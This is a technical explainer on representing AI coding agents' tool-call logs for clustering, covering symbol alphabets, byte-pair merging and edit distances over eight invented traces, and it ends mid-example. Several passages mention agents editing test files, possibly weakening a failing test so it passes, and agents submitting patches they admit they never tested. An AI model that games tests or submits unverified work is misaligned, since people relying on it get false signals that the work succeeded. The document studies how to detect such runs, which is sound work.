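# Representing AI agents' tool-call sequences for clustering

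## Tool-call logs, clustering and the example traces

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result, and calls another tool, until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. A coding agent can typically search a repository, read and edit files, run tests and submit a patch. Each run leaves a log of these calls, and anyone who operates agents soon has thousands of logs.

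Clustering means sorting items into groups whose members resemble each other, without fixing the groups in advance. To cluster runs by behaviour, an analyst must first decide what makes two logs similar. The analyst can count the changes needed to turn one list of calls into the other, count how often each run used each tool, tabulate which tool follows which, or use a language model to convert each log's text into a vector. The same runs can fall into quite different groups depending on that choice.

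Other fields were clustering sequences before AI agents existed. Since the 1980s, sociologists have recorded careers and family histories as sequences of states and grouped them. Much of the vocabulary below comes from the literature on "trace clustering" in process mining, the study of event logs from business software.

### From log to trace

A log entry for one tool call might look like this:

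```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:31Z",
  "id": "call_0417",
  "tool": "run_test",
  "arguments": {"path": "tests/test_dates.py"},
  "result": "1 failed, 11 passed"
}
```

The entry is made up, but most of its fields are standard. OpenTelemetry's *gen ai*, a list of common names for log fields, includes names for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result. Real logs are messier. An example in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the call (a weather lookup for Paris) in one message and the response ("rainy, 57°F") in another, linked by a shared identifier, so a parser has to join the two. Formats also differ between agents. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) needed a parser for each agent it covered. For AutoCodeRover, whose output is only semi-structured, it used a heuristic that looks for tool names in the text.

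That study describes a run as a sequence of triples: the agent's thought, its action, and the result. A *trace* is only the ordered list of tool calls an agent made in one run. Leaving out the thoughts may matter little, at least for some purposes. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used only actions and results to predict whether runs would succeed, because they found that the agent's reasoning added no signal. A list of tool names, however, also leaves out the results.

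A *symbol* is the label that stands for one tool call after the analyst has dropped or grouped details such as arguments. The *alphabet* is the finite set of symbols used to write all the traces. With S for search, R for read, E for edit, T for test and X for submit, the log entry above becomes a T, which omits the file path, the failing test and the time. The analyst must also choose how finely to divide calls into symbols, and this choice has large consequences.

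An *encoding* is a rule that either maps each trace t to a vector φ(t) or assigns a distance d(t, u) to each pair of traces t and u. A *collision* occurs when two different traces get the same vector, φ(t) = φ(u), or a distance of zero, d(t, u) = 0. Collisions are harmless when the traces differ only in ways the analyst doesn't care about. If the difference matters, a collision is a serious problem because a clustering algorithm that uses the encoding has no basis for separating the two traces.

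The strictest way to group traces is to require their labels to match step for step, which needs no encoding. De Koninck, Nelissen and colleagues (2021) use this rule to define a "grouped event log" in *Expert-driven Trace Clustering with Instance-level Constraints*. Exact matching may work for a short business process with a handful of variants, but agent runs are usually too long and too varied for it. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, and found that they averaged between 13.0 and 64.8 steps per run. With only five possible labels, there are already about 95 trillion different traces of twenty steps. Exact matching will therefore mostly group runs from agents that follow a fixed script, so an analyst who wants larger groups needs to group similar traces as well as identical ones.

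### Why people cluster traces

The simplest reason to cluster tool-call logs is that nobody can read them all. Gill and colleagues report that runs often span 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens each, a thousand runs total 100 million tokens.

Success rates are easy to collect but don't show how a run reached its result. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes GitHub issues. In one, the agent located the bug, patched it, verified the fix and submitted. In the other, it hit two dead ends, found the right file, noted that it ought to test the change, concluded that it couldn't run the server, and submitted anyway. The paper found the same pattern of admitting a limit and then submitting in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved ones. Those counts are too small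 to establish a link with failure, but they show that untested submissions can occur in both groups, which pass/fail results alone would not reveal.

Clusters can also expose faults that don't raise errors. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a log-analysis system and five production cases in which a cluster led its users to a fault. In one, a search tool silently mishandled valid patterns and reported no matches. The agents tried something else and often finished the task, so no single run looked broken, but a cluster of near-identical "search returned nothing" steps revealed the fault. In another, agents worked out the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure from scratch in run after run. These cases are decent examples of what an analyst hopes to find, but they are anecdotes from the system's developer, who gives no count of the clusters that didn't lead to a fault, and the clusters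 consist of single steps rather than whole runs.

Someone who already knows what to look for can skip clustering. Oderinwale's software, ProcGrep, answers queries such as "runs with no test before the final submission" directly from the traces. A language model can also read the runs. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used one to find recurring patterns in summaries of runs, merged these into 15, and then checked each run for them. One pattern, in which the agent abandons the graphical interface for the command line or other tools, appeared in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones. This method needs no distances between runs, but it takes a model call for every run, which Dar considers prohibitive at production volumes. Clustering is most useful when there are many runs, no known patterns to search for, and too little money to have a model read everything.

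### What the common algorithms need as input

The encoding and the clustering algorithm are separate choices, although some algorithms can't use some encodings. In *Selecting Optimal Trace Clustering Pipelines with AutoML*, Barbon Junior, Ceravolo and colleagues (2021) tried four encodings with three algorithms on 1,091 event logs. They assumed, with support from earlier work, that no encoding is best for every log.

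| Algorithm | Input it needs | What represents a cluster | Can it leave runs out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Vectors that it can average | The mean of the members | No |
| k-medoids | Pairwise distances | A real run, the medoid | No |
| Hierarchical (agglomerative) | Pairwise distances | Nothing built in | No |
| HDBSCAN | Pairwise distances, or vectors that supply them | Nothing built in | Yes, as noise |

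k-means starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the sum of squared distances between vectors and their centres. The step that matters here is the mean. Two vectors always have an average. Two traces don't: halfway between S R E T X and S R T E X, the third step would have to be half an edit and half a test.

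An *edit distance* is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trace into another. Plain k-means can't use it, because k-means needs coordinates for each trace and an edit distance gives only a number for each pair. An analyst can first compute coordinates that roughly reproduce the distances, but k-means then works on an approximation.

k-medoids avoids the mean by requiring each centre to be a member of the cluster. The *medoid* is the member with the smallest total distance to the others, and finding it takes only a table of pairwise distances. It has a practical advantage too, since the medoid is an actual run that somebody can open and read.

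Agglomerative clustering starts with each run in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, producing a tree that the analyst can cut at any height. It requires a rule for measuring the distance between clusters, such as the average distance between their members. Ward's method, a popular rule, assumes Euclidean distances between vectors. After preliminary tests, De Koninck and colleagues used it on tables of trace distances despite this assumption.

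The price of working from pairs is their number. Ten thousand runs make 49,995,000 pairs.

HDBSCAN finds groups of points that lie close together, keeps the groups that persist across a range of densities, and labels the remaining points as noise. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, uses a single density, which the user sets through a maximum distance between neighbours. Gill and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to the steps of 100 runs of one customer-service task, and it labelled some steps as noise. Noise points may be the best place to start reading when looking for rare behaviour. k-means assigns even unusual runs to a cluster and returns k clusters even if the data have no groups, which is one reason to check clusters before trusting them.

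### Reordering, repetition and unequal length

Three changes to a trace serve as tests for every encoding. *Reordering* puts the same symbols in a different order. *Repetition* makes a symbol or a short run of symbols recur, as when an agent edits and tests several times. *Unequal length* means two traces have different numbers of steps, whatever the cause. Repetition always lengthens a trace, but a detour that occurs only once can lengthen it too.

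Whether each of the three is signal or noise depends on the question. Order matters for checking whether agents verify their work, but it matters little for estimating tool costs, because a test costs about the same before an edit as after it.

Some repeated steps are more closely associated with failure than others. Oderinwale found that when DeepSeek-V3 ran inside Moatless, a program that steers how the model works, 80% of runs with five or more edits in a row failed, compared with 59% of runs without such a streak. Repeated reading looks much more benign. In Claude 4's runs, 60% of all transitions between steps went from one read to another, and the agent resolved 59.0% of its tasks, the largest share in the comparison. An encoding that collapses every repeat into a single symbol would lose the edit streaks along with the harmless repeated reads.

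Length is the trickiest of the three. Long runs fail more often, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which longer runs fail less often once task difficulty is held constant. Length also depends on the model. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which clustered 126 agent configurations by behaviour, reports that on mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding framework, weak models stop after short sequences while strong ones explore for more than 40 turns. A cluster of long runs could therefore contain hard tasks, capable models or stuck agents. An analyst studying effort will want length in the encoding, but one studying strategy will probably want to leave it out.

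### The eight example traces

The traces below are invented and much shorter than most real ones, so readers can check every calculation by hand. The tools match those in Oderinwale's SWE-bench data: search the repository, read a file, edit, run a test, and submit.

| Trace | Steps | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S R E T X | 5 | The agent finds the code, edits it, tests the edit and submits |
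| 2 | S R T E X | 5 | The agent tests first, then edits and submits; the last edit is never tested |
| 3 | S R E T E T E T X | 9 | An edit-test loop that goes round three times before submission |
| 4 | S R E R T R X | 7 | As Trace 1, with a read after the edit and another after the test |
| 5 | S R T R E R X | 7 | As Trace 2, with a read after the test and another after the edit |
| 6 | S R E T X | 5 | The same tool names as Trace 1, but the edit changes the test file instead of the code |
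| 7 | R R R T T T | 6 | Three reads, then three tests, and no submission |
| 8 | T T T R R R | 6 | Three tests, then three reads, and no submission |

Traces 1 and 2 differ only by a swap of two neighbouring steps, but the swap matters a great deal for verification. The problem with Trace 2 is that the agent runs no test after the edit. Testing before an edit isn't a fault in itself, since careful programmers do it to reproduce a bug.

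Traces 4 and 5 contain the same difference, but reads separate the edit from the test. This makes them a harder case for any encoding that covers only a few neighbouring steps at a time. Traces 7 and 8 are an extreme case of reordering, because each consists of the same two blocks, each with a single kind of step, in opposite orders.

Trace 3 illustrates repetition. Its agent does what the agent in Trace 1 does, but more times, presumably because the first two tests failed, though the symbols don't show that. The two traces follow the same strategy, but Trace 3 takes nearly twice as many steps, so whether they belong in the same cluster depends on the purpose of the clustering.

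Oderinwale's scoring scheme for coding runs gives 0.10 for at least two searches or reads before the first edit, 0.15 for any edit, 0.25 for a test within five steps after an edit, 0.10 for submitting, and a bonus of 0.10 for a test before the first edit. Traces 1, 3 and 4 each score 0.60, and Traces 2 and 5 each score 0.45. Oderinwale concedes that the point values are fairly arbitrary, but they sensibly separate the runs that tested after editing from those that didn't, whatever their length. Sorting by length would instead group Trace 4 with Trace 5, and Trace 1 with Trace 2.

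Trace 6 also scores 0.60, which is a problem because an agent that edits the test file may be correcting a bad test or making a failing test pass without fixing the bug. Either way, the only evidence is in the arguments of the edit call. The five symbols leave out those arguments, so Trace 6 is identical to Trace 1 before any encoding is applied, and no distance computed from the symbols can distinguish them.

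## Turning tool calls into symbols

If E stands for every edit, Traces 1 and 6 become the same string of symbols, so no encoding can separate them. Let σ be the rule that turns a run's calls into a string. A vector encoding of a run t is φ(t) = f(σ(t)), and a distance between runs t and u compares σ(t) with σ(u). Both depend only on the strings, so only a change to σ can separate the two traces.

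### How much detail to keep

The simplest rule keeps only the tool's name. An analyst can also include a class of argument, such as whether an edit changes code or a test file, or the result of the call. The table below applies each rule to three of the example traces, assuming that the first two tests in Trace 3 failed and all other tests passed.

| What the symbol records | Alphabet | Trace 1 | Trace 3 | Trace 6 |
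|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | S, R, E, T, X | S R E T X | S R E T E T E T X | S R E T X |
| Name, and kind of file edited | S, R, Ec, Et, T, X | S R Ec T X | S R Ec T Ec T Ec T X | S R Et T X |
| Name, and test result | S, R, E, T+, T−, X | S R E T+ X | S R E T− E T− E T+ X | S R E T+ X |

Splitting E into Ec (code) and Et (test file) separates Trace 6 from Trace 1. Including test results does not separate these two traces, but it does explain why the agent in Trace 3 kept going.

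Finer distinctions make the alphabet larger and the counts sparser. Five symbols form 25 ordered pairs, and six form 36. Marking each of the six as a success or an error would give 12 symbols and 144 pairs. Trace 3, the longest example, contains only eight pairs, so most counts would be zero, and similar runs could share few symbols. Unless the analyst specifies otherwise, an encoding will also treat Ec and Et as no more alike than an edit and a search.

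Real logs show both sides of this trade-off. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, a blog post about 730 runs each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, uses dozens of labels. Sonnet edited source files 5,217 times and test or bug-reproduction files 712 times, so the distinction between these edits, which matters for Trace 6, comes up often. But the label for checking a tool's version applies to only 8 calls across all 1,460 runs, too few to help with clustering. The post therefore groups its labels into broader activities and counts edits to test files as "verify". Trace 6 then becomes a run that looks around, verifies twice and never edits. This description is fair if the agent added a missing test, but very misleading if it weakened a failing one.

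Finer labels are also harder to get right. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses a rule-based parser to label the calls in 143,209 coding runs. The parser assigns each call one of ten operations and, where applicable, a role for the target file, which it infers from the path (a folder called "tests", for example). On a sample of 500 calls, it was checked against labels that at least five of six language models agreed on, and it matched 82.4% of the operations but only 77.0% of the file roles. Even a correct file role doesn't show whether an edit repaired a test or removed its checks. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 82.4% per call would mean that only about 2% of twenty-step traces had every operation correct. The true share is probably much higher, because the sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous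 commands, but long traces will still contain some wrong symbols.

Adding each call's result to its symbol requires deciding what counts as an error. nilenso labels a call "failed" only if the command itself fails. This happened in about 20% of GPT-5's steps, most notably because it kept calling an editing tool that exists in OpenAI's Codex but not in SWE-agent. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* also counts a failing test as an error. Trace 3 has no errors under nilenso's rule and two under the paper's.

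Some behaviour can only be identified from arguments and results together. The three tests in Trace 7 could be one failing command run three times or runs of three different test files. Badertdinov and Golubev count a repeated failure only when two consecutive failed calls have the same operations, normalised command and files, so their count can't be made from a string of T's.

### When one tool does everything

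Tool names are least useful when the agent works through a shell, a single tool that accepts any command as text. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of logs from Claude Code and Codex, shell commands make up 73.4% of tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes an extreme case in which the agent can read, search or edit the code only through the shell.

If B stands for any shell call and X still stands for submission, Traces 1, 2 and 6 all become B B B B X. Traces 4 and 5 become B B B B B B X, and Traces 7 and 8 become B B B B B B. Only Trace 3 has a unique string. The strings show only how long each run was and whether the agent submitted.

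The first word of a command is an unreliable basis for its symbol because common commands do several jobs. `cat` prints a file, but with a redirection it can also write one. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), writing with `cat` was the most common type among 153,496 commands that changed or ran something, at 29.2%. An alphabet that maps every `cat` to R would label all of those writes as reads. *FACET* (2026), which classifies 39,136 shell commands from successful runs, therefore also uses arguments, redirections and the contents of scripts. Its parser still can't fully recover commands that a script generates while running. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) combines the command word with the command's observed effect on the repository, which seems better when the log records that effect.

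Such rules also go out of date. `sed -i` changes a file, while `sed -n` prints selected lines. Badertdinov and Golubev found that `sed -n` accounted for 6.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's file reads and 57.7% of Opus 5's in the same type of framework. A parser that treated every `sed` as an edit would mislabel few of the older model's reads but more than half of the newer model's, which might then look like a dramatic change in strategy in the clustering.

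One shell call can also contain several commands, such as an edit followed by a test. *HarnessBridge* (2026) gives each turn a single category, using the highest-priority rule that any of its commands satisfies. If the agent in Trace 1 edited and tested in one call, that method would lose one of the two steps. Badertdinov and Golubev instead keep an ordered list of the operations inside each call, so an analyst can rebuild S R E T X.

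### Batches of calls and steps without calls

Many models can issue several calls in one message, before seeing the results. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agent runs that develop scientific ideas, messages with tool calls average 3.27 calls each and contain up to 13. The log has to list these calls in some order, but that order is weak evidence of how the agent behaves. *SimpleTool* (2026) shuffles earlier parallel calls in its training data for this reason.

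An analyst can sort the calls within each batch so that a search and a read always appear in the same order. Sorting removes accidental differences but can create false sequences. An agent that issues an edit and a test together may not have tested the edit, yet alphabetical sorting produces E T, as if the test followed the edit. Treating each batch as a single symbol avoids the false order, but five tools then need up to 31 symbols, even if repeated calls within a batch are ignored.

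Batches also make length ambiguous, because a trace can be measured in calls or in turns. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, reports that Seed-2.1-Pro averages 1.80 calls per turn and Grok-4.5 averages 2.06, while some other models average at least four. Twelve calls would take Seed-2.1-Pro about seven turns, but a model that makes four calls per turn would need only three. All traces should therefore use the same unit, and individual calls are usually easier to defend than turns.

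Batches can also make it harder to match calls to their results. IdeaTrail's call identifiers are unique only within a batch, and 723 of its runs reuse them, so joining calls to results across a whole run can attach a result to the wrong call. With symbols such as T+ and T−, the resulting trace would be wrong but look valid.

Some of an agent's messages contain no tool call (3.1% in IdeaTrail). The definition of a trace leaves such messages out, whereas HarnessBridge puts them in a separate class, "reasoning_only". A placeholder for them is useful when the missing call explains how a run ended. nilenso found 770 empty actions in Sonnet's runs and 854 in GPT-5's, typically because the agent had hit a usage limit or filled its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Traces 7 and 8 both end without submission, and five symbols can't show whether those agents gave up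 or ran out of context.

### One alphabet for 43 frameworks

The same action can have different names in different agent frameworks, the programs that supply a model's tools and workflow. Badertdinov and Golubev report that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a framework similar to SWE-agent and 92.4% in Claude Code. Clustering by raw tool names would therefore tend to separate runs of the same model. The usual remedy is a hand-written table that maps tool names to shared categories. In *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, Mao (2026) instead proposes forming the categories by clustering text embeddings of the calls.

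Sorting different agents' tool calls into the same categories doesn't make their counts comparable. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal agents, sorts the actions of Codex and Claude Code into the same four groups but compares counts only within each framework, because a fine-grained shell command in Codex and a coarser tool call in Claude Code represent different amounts of work.

Same Signal, Different Semantics attempts a shared alphabet on a much larger scale, with 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 43 frameworks. Extracting the actions required 45 parsers for 15 families of log format. The parsers map 184 patterns (97 for structured tool calls and 87 for shell commands) to six categories.

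| Category | Typical actions | Example symbols it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Searching, listing and viewing files | S, R |
| Modification | Editor commands, patches, `sed` | E |
| Test | Running pytest or unittest | T |
| Navigation | Changing directory | None |
| Utility | git, installing packages, submitting | X |
| Unknown | Anything unclassifiable | None |

The classifier agreed well with human labels on 500 turns from five frameworks (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was above 0.85). The median configuration (one model in one framework) had 0.4% unknown actions. One configuration had 65%, and the study excluded it from the analyses of action types. Unlike the five example symbols, the alphabet uses the same symbol for searches and reads. It also leaves Traces 1 and 6 identical.

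For part of its analysis, the study adds to each category whether the previous turn produced an error and whether the step falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. This gives up to 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 symbols. In Trace 3, the agent does the same thing three times, but its edits get three different symbols: "modification, no previous error, early", "modification, after an error, middle" and "modification, after an error, late". Added context can therefore hide repetition as well as show the circumstances of a step.

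The study clusters configurations rather than single runs, and it doesn't use these strings directly. It summarises each of the 126 configurations by 16 features, such as the share of exploration, the median length and the error rate. It then standardises the features, reduces them to three dimensions with principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and applies k-means. This gives five types, from long exploratory runs with a median of 44 turns to compact ones with a median of 10.

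The researchers chose five clusters partly by judgement. The silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and well separated, was 0.40 for four clusters and 0.32 for five. They still chose five because four would merge agents that locate code before editing with agents that alternate edits and tests. This reason is sensible, but it makes the five types more a useful description than a discovery of natural groups.

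The study's main finding is that the same pattern of symbols can be associated with success in one configuration and failure in another. The study compared resolved and unresolved runs within each configuration. Runs with lower error rates succeeded more often in 47 configurations and less often in 48. Testing after a modification, the rule that separates Trace 1 from Trace 2, was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. A cluster of runs with many errors, or with no final test, may therefore indicate trouble for one agent but ordinary work for another.

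The study attributes much of this variation to frameworks, and the evidence is good for run length. Framework identity accounts for 64% of the variation between configurations in how strongly length relates to success, while model family accounts for 10%. For error rate, the framework's apparent contribution was no larger than random relabelling could produce. The variation for error rate looks real, but its cause is unknown. It could be partly because different agents have trouble with different tasks.

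### Merging frequent pairs

Analysts can also derive larger symbols from the data with byte-pair encoding, a file-compression method that became a standard way to build vocabularies for language models. The method counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats until the alphabet reaches a chosen size. *Subwords as Skills* (2023) applied it to action sequences in reinforcement learning, and *CIPO* (2026) to tool calls.

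In Trace 3, S R E T E T E T X, the pair E T occurs three times, T E twice, and S R, R E and T X once each. The first merge therefore creates the symbol ET:

S R ET ET ET X

The most frequent pair is now ET followed by ET, which has two overlapping occurrences. Merging from left to right gives S R ETET ET X, so the three identical loops become one double loop and one single loop. CIPO sets a maximum length for merged patterns, which limits how many loops can be merged into one symbol.

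In practice, the method pools its counts over many traces. Across all eight examples, S R comes first with six occurrences and E T comes second with five. Trace 1 then becomes SR ET X, Trace 2 becomes SR T E X, and Trace 3 becomes SR ET ET ET X.

These two merges reduce the difference in length between Traces 1 and 3 from four symbols to two and keep the number of loops visible. Further merging can obscure that number. Once ETET is a symbol, a run with one loop contains ET and a run with two contains ETET, so the runs have no loop symbol in common under an encoding that compares whole symbols. Merged symbols also record some of the order of calls. Traces 1 and 2 use each tool equally often, but only Trace 1 contains ET. This doesn't help with Traces 4 and 5, because a read always separates their edits from their tests.

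Oderinwale applied byte-pair encoding to public SWE-bench traces from ten agents, with 278 to 499 tasks per agent. Seven use SWE-agent: four Claude models, two GPT models and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on Claude 3.7's runs. The other three are DARS with DeepSeek-R1, Agentless with Claude 3.5 and Moatless with DeepSeek-V3.

To choose the alphabet's size, Oderinwale used the V-measure, which compares a clustering with known labels. It combines homogeneity h (each cluster contains only one label) and completeness c (all items with the same label share a cluster). With G for the clusters, A for the labels and H for entropy, the uncertainty in bits:

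h = 1 − H(A|G) / H(A)

c = 1 − H(G|A) / H(G)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Suppose two agents have two runs each, and every run gets its own cluster. Homogeneity is 1. Completeness is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, because identifying a run's cluster among the four takes two bits, and knowing which agent produced the run provides only one. V is about 0.67 even though the clustering has grouped nothing, so a V-measure is hard to interpret without a baseline.

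The score rose with the size of the alphabet, levelled off between 128 and 256 symbols with a peak of 0.644 at 192, and then fell. Oderinwale describes the peak as the point where the vocabulary is stable and defines the measure in terms of actions and procedures, but the plotted scores use the agents' identities as labels. Choosing 192 therefore favours symbols that distinguish agents, which helps to identify an agent but hinders an analyst who wants to group runs by strategy across agents.

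Agentless follows a fixed script, and its runs average 13.0 steps. Its compression ratio is 0.077, or one thirteenth, and the entropy of its symbols is zero, so byte-pair encoding has apparently reduced every run to the same single symbol. All 300 runs collide, whether or not they solved their task. This makes the agent easy to identify but makes it impossible to find groups among its runs.

Merging has a milder effect on other agents. Claude 4's runs average 64.8 steps and Claude 3.5's average 32.7 in SWE-agent. If the compression ratios (0.417 and 0.559) are the share of symbols left after merging, the averages fall to about 27 and 18. Merging shortens the more repetitive agent's runs more, so it narrows differences in length but doesn't remove them.

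Oderinwale also tried PrefixSpan, which finds frequent patterns even when other steps come in between, and found that byte-pair encoding separated the agents better. But PrefixSpan could well work better for determining whether an agent tests its edits. The pattern "an edit, then a test at any later point" occurs in Traces 1, 3, 4 and 6 but not in 2 and 5, while the merged symbol ET misses Trace 4.

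## Edit and alignment distances

An edit distance is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one trace into another. It compares whole traces, so it reflects the difference between Traces 4 and 5, which the merged symbol ET does not capture. The standard version, the Levenshtein distance, gives every insertion, deletion and substitution a weight of 1. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

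### The recurrence

Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of a trace t and the first j symbols of a trace u. Emptying a trace of i symbols takes i deletions, so d(i, 0) = i. Building a trace of j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so d(0, j) = j. Every other value depends on three smaller ones:

```
d(i, j) = the smallest of
    d(i−1, j) + 1          delete symbol i of t
    d(i, j−1) + 1          insert symbol j of u
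    d(i−1, j−1) + c        c = 0 if the two symbols match,
                           c = 1 for a substitution
```

The table below applies this rule to Trace 1 (down the side) and Trace 2 (along the top).

| | – | S | R | T | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
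| X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 1 in row E, column E is the cost of turning S R E into S R T E, which takes one insertion. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full traces, 2. Working backwards through the choices that led to that cell produces an alignment, a pairing of steps that keeps their order and allows gaps:

```
Trace 1:   S  R  E  T  –  X
Trace 2:   S  R  –  T  E  X
```

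Two other alignments also give a distance of 2. One keeps the edit in place and moves the test, and the other substitutes both symbols. Two sequences have only one distance between them, but more than one alignment may produce it.

Molecular biologists use a closely related family of methods, sequence alignment, which maximises a similarity score instead of minimising a distance. Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based similarity measures for the structural comparison of process traces*, say the two approaches generally give equivalent results. Nguyen, Isahagian and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing Process Traces for Analysis Tasks*, consider a chain of edits easy to interpret, but Schreiber and colleagues object that the distance doesn't show whether the edits come from a loop or from new activities. Both have a point, because a person can read the alignment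 but a clustering algorithm receives only the distance.

For traces of m and n steps, the table has (m + 1)(n + 1) cells, so doubling both lengths roughly quadruples the work. Two runs of 65 steps, about the average for Claude 4 in Oderinwale's data, need 4,356 cells. Comparing all 49,995,000 pairs among ten thousand such runs takes nearly 220 billion cells. An analyst can save some of this work by processing identical strings only once. If only close neighbours matter, lower bounds that are quick to compute can also rule out many pairs. The distance is never less than the difference in length, and counts of short substrings give another bound.

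Nguyen and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing many symbols with fewer, broader ones and then collapsing adjacent repeats. They prove that replacing symbols never increases an edit distance, so a search for close traces in the smaller alphabet can return false matches but can't miss a true one. Collapsing repeats removes that guarantee. For example, R R R and R T R are one substitution apart, but after collapsing they become R and R T R, which are two insertions apart. In a semiconductor manufacturing log with 1,066 activity types, the guarantee failed for at most 0.033% of more than 177,000 pairs. The rate may be higher for agent traces with five or six symbols, where adjacent repeats are probably much more common.

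### Which operations to allow

The Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth operation, swapping two adjacent symbols, which counts as one edit. This reduces the distance between Traces 1 and 2 from 2 to 1. The distance between Traces 4 and 5 stays at 2 because a read separates the edit from the test. The same change in verification therefore counts half as much when the two steps are adjacent.

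The indel distance allows insertions and deletions but not substitutions. For traces of lengths m and n, it equals m + n − 2L, where L is the length of the longest sequence of symbols that appears in both traces in the same order, with gaps allowed. For traces 1 and 2, that sequence is S R T X, so their distance is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. For traces 4 and 5, it has five symbols, for instance S R T R X, so their distance is 7 + 7 − 10 = 4.

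The edit distance between two traces can depend on which operations are allowed. *Prototype Selection Based on Clustering and Conformance Metrics for Model Discovery* (Fani Sani, Boltenhagen and van der Aalst, 2019) gives the traces a c f e d and a f c a d as an example and reports an indel distance of 4. The Levenshtein distance for the same pair, which also allows substitutions, is 3, and allowing adjacent swaps as well reduces it to 2. If a report mentions only "edit distance", readers can't tell which of the three was used.

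### Cheap swaps and expensive loops

Here are the Levenshtein distances between all the example traces. Traces 1 and 6 share a row because their strings are identical.

| | 1 and 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
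| 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The Levenshtein distance between two traces is above 0 whenever their symbols differ, so Traces 1 and 6 are the only collision. Its weakness is that it can make the wrong differences large.

Traces 1 and 2 are 2 apart because only one of the agents tested its edit, while traces 1 and 4 are 2 apart only because one agent read two more files. Traces 1, 2, 5 and 4 form a square with sides of 2. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 5 groups the runs by whether the agent tested its edit, and pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 groups them by length. Both groupings have the same total distance, so they score equally under k-medoids, even though the grouping by testing is the useful one.

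The result is worse for Trace 3. It follows the same strategy as Trace 1, but its distance from Trace 1 is 4, the same as for Trace 7, whose agent never edits or submits anything. In general, a run that goes through the edit-test loop k times is at distance 2(k − 1) from Trace 1, because each additional round requires two insertions. With four rounds, the distance is 6, which is greater than the distance from Trace 1 to any five-step trace, however unrelated.

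Moving a block of steps adds just as much distance. Traces 7 and 8 contain the same reads and tests in opposite orders, but their distance is 6, the maximum for two traces of six steps, because Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving several steps together. Allowing adjacent swaps reduces the distance only to 5. Repetition and moved blocks therefore have the most influence on the clusters, while a single swap has little effect, even when it determines whether the agent checked its work.

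Process-mining researchers have made the same complaint about loops. Schreiber and colleagues point out that turning A into A A A takes as many edits as turning it into A X Y, although the first only repeats A and the second adds two new activities. In *Context Aware Trace Clustering*, Bose and van der Aalst want abacd and abacacacd in the same cluster because a single loop over "ac" could have generated both, but the two traces are 4 edits apart.

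Edit distance can still be useful for finding typical runs. Fani Sani and colleagues used k-medoids with an indel distance to pick representative traces from event logs, then derived a process model from those traces alone. On one log of 13,087 traces, the model's fit to the full log fell from 1.00 to 0.75, but its precision rose from 0.12 to 0.74. Precision is low when a model permits a lot of behaviour that never occurred. This shows that a few medoids can represent a messy log, but not that each cluster corresponds to one strategy.

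### Adjusting for length

Long traces have more room to differ, so analysts often divide the distance by the length of the longer trace, which is the largest value the distance can take. Traces 1 and 2 then score 2/5 = 0.40, and Traces 1 and 3 score 4/9 = 0.44, so the swap and the loop are now almost equally far from Trace 1. Traces 1 and 4 score 2/7 = 0.29, which breaks the tie in the square, and pairing the traces by testing now gives a lower total than pairing them by length. This improvement is accidental. It occurs because dividing by length makes a swap between two short traces count for more than two extra reads in a longer one.

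This normalisation breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Consider the strings E T, T E and E T E:

- E T to T E: 2/2 = 1
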